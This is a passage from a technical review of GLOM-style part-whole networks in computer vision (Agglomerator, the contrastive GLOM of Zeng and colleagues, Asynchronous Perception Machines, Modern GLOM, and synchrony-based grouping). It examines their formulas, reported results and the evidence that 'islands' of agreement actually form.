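| Simpler activation functions | 12.6% |
| No attention between columns | 12.7% |
| Linear networks between levels | 13.5% |
| Linear layer after the columns | 15.8% |
| Linear layer in place of the first convolutions | 17.2% |

Removing attention made no difference to accuracy, although attention is the only way one column can influence another. The classifier evidently did not need the locations to agree. Simplifying the layers before and after the columns reduced accuracy the most, and those layers are not specific to GLOM.

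Garau and colleagues argue that attention and the original activation functions are necessary for islands to emerge. Their evidence is a set of pictures in which an arrow at each location represents that location's vector, reduced to two dimensions. In a version with five levels, neighbouring arrows point in different directions at the bottom level, form several groups in the middle, and two at the top, one for the object and one for the background. This pattern would be a nested hierarchy if it held in general, but the pictures show only a few examples, and the researchers did not compare the groups with parts marked by people.

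They also present a second kind of interpretability. When they reduced the network's outputs for CIFAR-10 to two dimensions, animals and vehicles overlapped by 2%, compared with 12% for a ResNet and 24% for a vision transformer. This overlap reflects how well the network groups related categories, such as horses with other animals, which a network could do without dividing any image into parts.

In *Agglomerator++*, Sambugaro, Garau and colleagues test the successor on the same five datasets and again claim that it is more interpretable than other leading approaches.

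### Measuring whether the islands grow

Zeng, Song and colleagues, in *Agreement aware and dissimilarity oriented GLOM*, published at the computer vision conference ICCV in 2025, replaced the pictures with a number. They scale every vector at a level to length 1 and calculate how much the vectors vary around their mean:

V = (1/N) Σ_i ‖f_i − μ‖²

where f_i is the scaled vector at location i, μ is the mean of these vectors and N is the number of locations. Their printed formula also divides by the number of dimensions, but one of the values they report, 0.544, would then be impossible for vectors with two or more dimensions, so they presumably left that step out.

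Because every f_i has length 1, the formula simplifies to V = 1 − ‖μ‖², where ‖μ‖² is the average cosine over all pairs of locations. V is 0 if all the vectors are identical. If a level has four islands of equal size whose vectors are at right angles, the average cosine is 1/4 and V is 0.75. If these merge into two such islands at the next level, V falls to 0.5. In GLOM, V should fall in this way from the bottom level to the top.

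Zeng and colleagues found the reverse in Agglomerator, whose vectors varied more at the top level than at the bottom on all five datasets. They attribute this to the difficulty of getting vectors to agree, but the training may also encourage it. Agglomerator joins the top-level vectors from all locations into one long vector before passing them to the next layer. The network can then store different information at each location, and nothing in the loss rewards agreement.

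The result is good evidence against the claim that Agglomerator forms larger islands at higher levels. A low V would be weaker evidence for the claim, because V measures overall similarity, not islands. The seven vectors in the earlier example, each rotated 10 degrees further than the last, have no clear boundary and give a V of about 0.12. Two perfectly uniform islands of equal size, with vectors 40 degrees apart, give the same value. Complete collapse gives the lowest value. A better measure would compare the variation within islands with the variation between them, and check whether each island at one level lies inside an island at the next.

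### The contrastive term

To make the vectors agree, Zeng and colleagues added a fifth contribution to each update, which they call a contrastive agreement enhancer. It calculates the cosine between every pair of vectors at a level and divides the pairs into two groups. At the bottom level, pairs with a cosine of at least 0 count as positive and the others as negative. At the top level, the threshold is −0.2, so more pairs count as positive. The new term is

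A = softmax(S₊) f − S₋ f

where S₊ contains the cosines of the positive pairs and S₋ those of the negative pairs. The first part averages the vectors in positive pairs, and the second part is meant to push negative pairs apart.

As printed, the second part does the opposite. Take two vectors, a = (1, 0) and b = (−0.6, 0.8), with a cosine of −0.6. They form a negative pair, so the first part leaves each of them unchanged. The term then gives

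a − (−0.6) b = (1, 0) + 0.6 · (−0.6, 0.8) = (0.64, 0.48)

and changes b to (0, 0.8) in the same way. The cosine between the new vectors is +0.6. With a plus sign in the formula instead of the minus, it would have been −0.97, as intended.

This may be a misprint, and the network also learns how much weight to give the term. But it affects how to interpret V. With the new term, V was lower than in Agglomerator at both levels and lowest at the top, which Zeng and colleagues present as the pattern GLOM predicts. A term that pulled dissimilar vectors together would also lower V, without forming distinct islands.

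The CIFAR-10 pictures suggest that some distinct islands remain. With the new term, the top level separates the object from the background more clearly. As with Agglomerator, the islands were not compared with labelled parts.

Zeng and colleagues also replaced the layers that read the top level. Their new output head slides a window over the grid and combines the vectors in each window into one, giving more weight to vectors that differ from their neighbours. Passing on fewer vectors reduced the network from 72 million weights to 2 million.

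| Error | smallNORB | MNIST | Fashion-MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agglomerator | 0.01% | 0.30% | 7.43% | 11.15% | 40.97% | 72 million |
| Zeng and colleagues | 0.01% | 0.30% | 5.10% | 10.90% | 41.31% | 2 million |

The smaller network does about as well as Agglomerator, and clearly better on Fashion-MNIST. It also shows that nearly all of Agglomerator's 72 million weights were in the layers that read the columns, rather than in the columns.

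The two changes had very different effects on CIFAR-10:

| Output head | Contrastive term | Error | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | no | 9.1% | 72 million |
| Original | yes | 9.0% | 72 million |
| New | no | 11.6% | 2 million |
| New | yes | 10.9% | 2 million |

The contrastive term lowered the error by 0.7 points with the new head, but only from 9.1% to 9.0% with the original head. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the term becomes useful once the redundant vectors are gone. Even so, their large baseline without either change was more accurate than both their final network and the published Agglomerator.

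The new head was also only slightly better than ordinary pooling, with an error of 10.9% compared with 11.1% for both average and max pooling. If the contrastive term does produce better islands, they have so far made little difference to the network's recognition accuracy.

### Asynchronous Perception Machines

In *Asynchronous Perception Machine for Test Time Training*, Modi and Rawat (2024) kept a different part of GLOM. They built the whole network as a neural field, the kind of network Hinton had proposed for top-down prediction. Hinton had also written that a percept in GLOM "really is a field".

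Their network uses a convolutional layer to compress the whole image into a single vector. It copies this vector to every location and adds a code for each position. A five-layer network then turns each copy into a description of its location. The columns do not communicate, so the computer can process them in any order and in small batches to save memory. The design lacks GLOM's attention between locations, separate bottom-up and top-down networks, and stack of levels.

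Modi and Rawat used the network for test-time training, which adjusts a network to each test image before classifying it. The procedure has four steps:

1. Start with random weights.
2. Run the image once through a teacher, a large pretrained network called CLIP that matches images with text, to get one vector for the whole image.
3. Train the small network for about 20 steps, until the average of its location vectors is close to the teacher's vector.
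4. Choose the class whose name has the text vector closest to that average.

With a small version of CLIP as the teacher, average accuracy on ImageNet and four altered versions of it rose from 59.1% to 62.6%. An earlier method, which adjusts the text instead, reached 62.4%. With a much larger teacher, accuracy rose from 81.4% to 84.9%. The procedure took about half as much computation as running the teacher at every step.

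These gains are hard to explain because a perfect copy of the teacher's vector would give the teacher's answers. Any improvement must come from differences between the copy and the original. Accuracy after copying a teacher also does not show whether the network represents parts and wholes.

The evidence for islands is again visual. Modi and Rawat trained on one image for 250 steps and plotted the location vectors with t-SNE, a method for drawing high-dimensional vectors in two or three dimensions. They report that the elements of the scene gradually formed clusters and that wholes broke into smaller parts.

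It is difficult to see how this training could produce such clusters. If f_1 to f_n are the location vectors, f̄ is their average and c is the teacher's vector, the loss is ‖f̄ − c‖². Its gradient with respect to every f_i is

(2/n)(f̄ − c)

which is the same at every location. The loss therefore contains no information about which locations belong to the dog and which to the grass. In these experiments, the shared vector was also the same everywhere, and the network received no separate view of the local patch. Differences between locations start from the position codes and the random weights, so an untrained network would have been an essential control.

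The other way of training the network does provide local information. Modi and Rawat trained it on many images to reproduce the entire grid of vectors from the last layer of DINOv2, a vision transformer that learned without labels. The copied grid closely matched the original and grouped similar regions of an image. But this grouping comes from DINOv2 and has only one level. The experiment shows that a network can compute such a grid one location at a time, which supports the idea of a field, but it does not show that GLOM's procedure creates islands.

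Modi and Rawat were much more critical of the design two years later. *Modern GLOM* (2026) acknowledges that the vectors inside the earlier network were "severely collapsing" when that network had to learn classification from labels. One could still average the vectors to classify an image, but attempts to assign each pixel to an object ended in "utter failure". The paper also calls the reliance on a teacher an obvious flaw, because someone must first train the teacher at large scale.

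### Modern GLOM

The redesigned network restores much of what the first one left out. An encoder produces a vector for every location at every level, and separate bottom-up and top-down networks connect adjacent levels.

Its training has an inner loop, which needs no labels, and an outer loop, which uses them. The inner loop works like this:

1. The part vectors average with similar ones in a small neighbourhood, and so do the whole vectors.
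2. The bottom-up network turns each part vector into a vote for the whole, and the network combines the vote with the current whole vector.
3. The top-down network predicts the part from the updated whole.
4. The difference between the prediction and the part vector trains the top-down network. The part vector also moves slightly towards the prediction.

The outer loop then trains the encoder and the bottom-up networks, usually to predict labels.

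*Modern GLOM* tries to keep the vectors for a part and its whole from becoming identical by holding them at a fixed angle, which it calls a "canonical lock". The first demonstrations use one whole vector and three part vectors. The network made the parts perpendicular to the whole in about 30 steps when the parts started in different directions, and in about 60 when all four vectors started out identical.

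The paper acknowledges an obvious objection, that random vectors in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular anyway. It argues that a network could learn other angles too, but demonstrating this would have been a better answer.

It also draws a straight line through the two results to predict the number of steps from the starting angle. The line correctly predicts about 22.5 steps for 225 degrees, but 225 degrees is 135 degrees when measured the other way round, and for 135 the line predicts 37.5 steps. The plotted curve also crosses zero near 40 and 60 steps, so a wrong prediction could easily have looked correct. The comparison with the time people take to rotate an object mentally is therefore very speculative.

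Another part of the design seems to hinder the formation of islands. Training encourages the top-down network to become the inverse of the bottom-up network, so that going up and then down returns the original part. But an invertible function never gives the same output for two different inputs. If the nose and the mouth have different part vectors, their face vectors must also differ, whereas in GLOM they should be the same. Training enforces invertibility only through a penalty, so the network can partly violate it. A top-down network that also received the location would avoid the conflict.

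The main illustration is a five-level hierarchy for photographs of faces. The lowest level has 11 classes, including the left eyebrow, the nose and the upper lip. Higher levels merge these into 7, 5, 3 and finally 2 classes, the face and the background. The network has one classifier for each level and assigns every pixel a class at each level.

This is a nested hierarchy, but it comes from the labels. Every face has the same tree of classes, so one table gives the higher classes for each of the 11 lowest ones. If an ordinary network labelled the lowest level, the table would give the other four levels.

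Looking up the higher-level labels in a table, starting from the lowest-level ones, might be more accurate. For one face, the network's accuracies from the lowest level to the highest are 91.9%, 90.0%, 91.6%, 96.9% and 98.2%. A correct part label always maps to the correct whole, so a table lookup from the lowest level would have been at least 91.9% accurate at the second. The network was only 90.0% accurate there, so it must have given some pixels the right part but a whole to which that part does not belong. The five levels of labels are therefore not guaranteed to form a tree.

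*Modern GLOM* also claims that the network can learn from a single training image and then handle a whole test set with "competitive accuracies", but it defers the quantitative results to a later paper. Until those results exist, the work is mainly a proposal with one illustration that depends on labels.

### Grouping in ordinary transformers

Islands might also form in networks not designed to produce them. In a vision transformer, each patch of the image has a vector, and attention repeatedly mixes the vectors of similar patches. If the patches on a dog ended up with similar vectors, the transformer would have solved at least part of the grouping problem without GLOM.

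There is some evidence that this happens at one level. DINOv2, whose vectors Modi and Rawat copied, learned without labels, but its vectors still group similar regions of an image. *Modern GLOM* mentions that Modi, Vineet and Rawat had earlier found islands of agreement in a video transformer trained only for recognition. Modi and Rawat also describe GroupViT, a transformer with extra vectors that collect information from groups of patches. It learned to divide images into regions by category, although it was trained only on images and accompanying text.

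However, patches may have similar vectors either because they belong to the same object or because they belong to objects of the same kind. If two dogs stand side by side, their patches may have similar vectors because both animals are dogs, and the vectors then don't show which patches belong to which dog. GLOM's vectors need to show both what is at each location and which patches belong together, since two faces in different poses should form two islands. Dividing an image by category doesn't test for this, because it gives both dogs the same label. A test of object binding would need several objects of the same kind, to check whether the vectors distinguish patches on one from patches on another.

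The evidence for nested grouping is worse. The 2024 design was based on the assumption that the inner layers of a transformer naturally encode parts and wholes, which *Modern GLOM* reports "quickly proved to be wrong". It also mentions a recent suggestion that attention over the whole image prevents such hierarchies from emerging and inverts them instead. An inverted hierarchy would resemble Zeng and colleagues' finding that the top level of Agglomerator had the least agreement.

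Even if the islands in a transformer did grow from layer to layer, that would not be enough to show a part-whole hierarchy, because averaging alone makes vectors more similar over time, as in the smoothing example. The layers of a transformer also correspond to GLOM's time steps, not to its levels, so a transformer might represent the eye in an early layer and overwrite it with the face later. To find a nested hierarchy within one layer, a researcher would have to identify separate components of the vectors, one shared across the eye and another shared across the face.

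### Grouping by synchrony

Other networks group features by timing or direction instead of by similarity of the whole vector. Each unit has a magnitude, which indicates how strongly a feature is present, and a phase, an angle that indicates which object the feature belongs to. Two vertical edges can then have the same magnitude but belong to different objects.

Two signals of strength 1 add up to 2 if their phases match and cancel out if their phases are 180 degrees apart. A unit therefore responds most strongly to features that the network has already assigned to the same object.

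Löwe and colleagues first built such a network with complex numbers, which have one phase each. In 2023 they extended it to "rotating features", which are vectors with more than two dimensions whose direction replaces the phase. The extra dimensions make it easier to keep objects apart, because ten dimensions allow ten directions at right angles to each other and a plane allows only two. *Modern GLOM* describes the method as an alternative to slots, a fixed number of vectors that compete to represent the objects in an image.

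One direction per feature provides one level of grouping. An edge that belongs to an eye, a face and a person would need three assignments, but its direction can match only one group exactly. A network could represent a nested hierarchy with small differences in direction between parts of the same whole and large differences between wholes. For example, if the parts of one face had directions of 10 and 20 degrees, and those of another had 190 and 200, a strict threshold would separate all four parts and a loose one would separate only the two faces. However, nothing in the basic method ensures this arrangement.

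Artificial Kuramoto oscillatory neurons, introduced by Miyato and colleagues in 2025, let the units synchronise through their own dynamics. They take their name from a standard model of coupled oscillators, in which each phase changes according to

dθ_i/dt = ω_i + K Σ_j sin(θ_j − θ_i)

where ω_i is the natural speed of oscillator i and K is the strength of the coupling. If K is positive, each oscillator moves towards the phases of the others.

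If two oscillators have the same natural speed, the difference between their phases normally shrinks to zero. If their natural speeds differ by an amount D that is less than 2K, both keep turning but settle at a constant phase difference δ, where sin δ = D/(2K). For example, δ is 30 degrees when D equals K.

In *Modern GLOM*, the angle between a part and its whole should be fixed in this way. But *Modern GLOM* notes that Kuramoto neurons synchronise within a level, while its own network synchronises one level with the next. Synchrony within a level can form the equivalent of an island, but does not relate that island to a larger one. The Kuramoto design therefore offers one level of grouping, and a hierarchy would require a further connection between levels.

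Krause attention, which Liu and colleagues presented in 2026, instead changes the averaging in a transformer. *Modern GLOM* describes it as a constrained form of attention that appears to promote clusters. Ordinary attention gives every location some weight, so all three locations in the smoothing example eventually merged.

A constraint can prevent this. The three vectors were (1, 0), (0.9, 0.436) and (0, 1). Suppose each location ignores any vector whose cosine with its own is below 0.5. The first two attend only to each other and converge on the direction of (0.95, 0.218), while the third attends only to itself. Its cosine with the other two settles at 0.22, still below the threshold, so the two islands remain separate however long the averaging continues.

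A single threshold again gives one level of grouping. Several thresholds could give several levels, with a strict one for parts and a looser one for wholes, much as Zeng and colleagues use a lower threshold at the top of their network. *Modern GLOM* combines a similar constraint with neighbourhoods that grow at higher levels. Each location attends to its four most similar neighbours early in training and eventually to only one. Larger neighbourhoods allow larger islands, but an island at one level could still be split between different islands at the next. Nesting would therefore have to come from the connections between levels.
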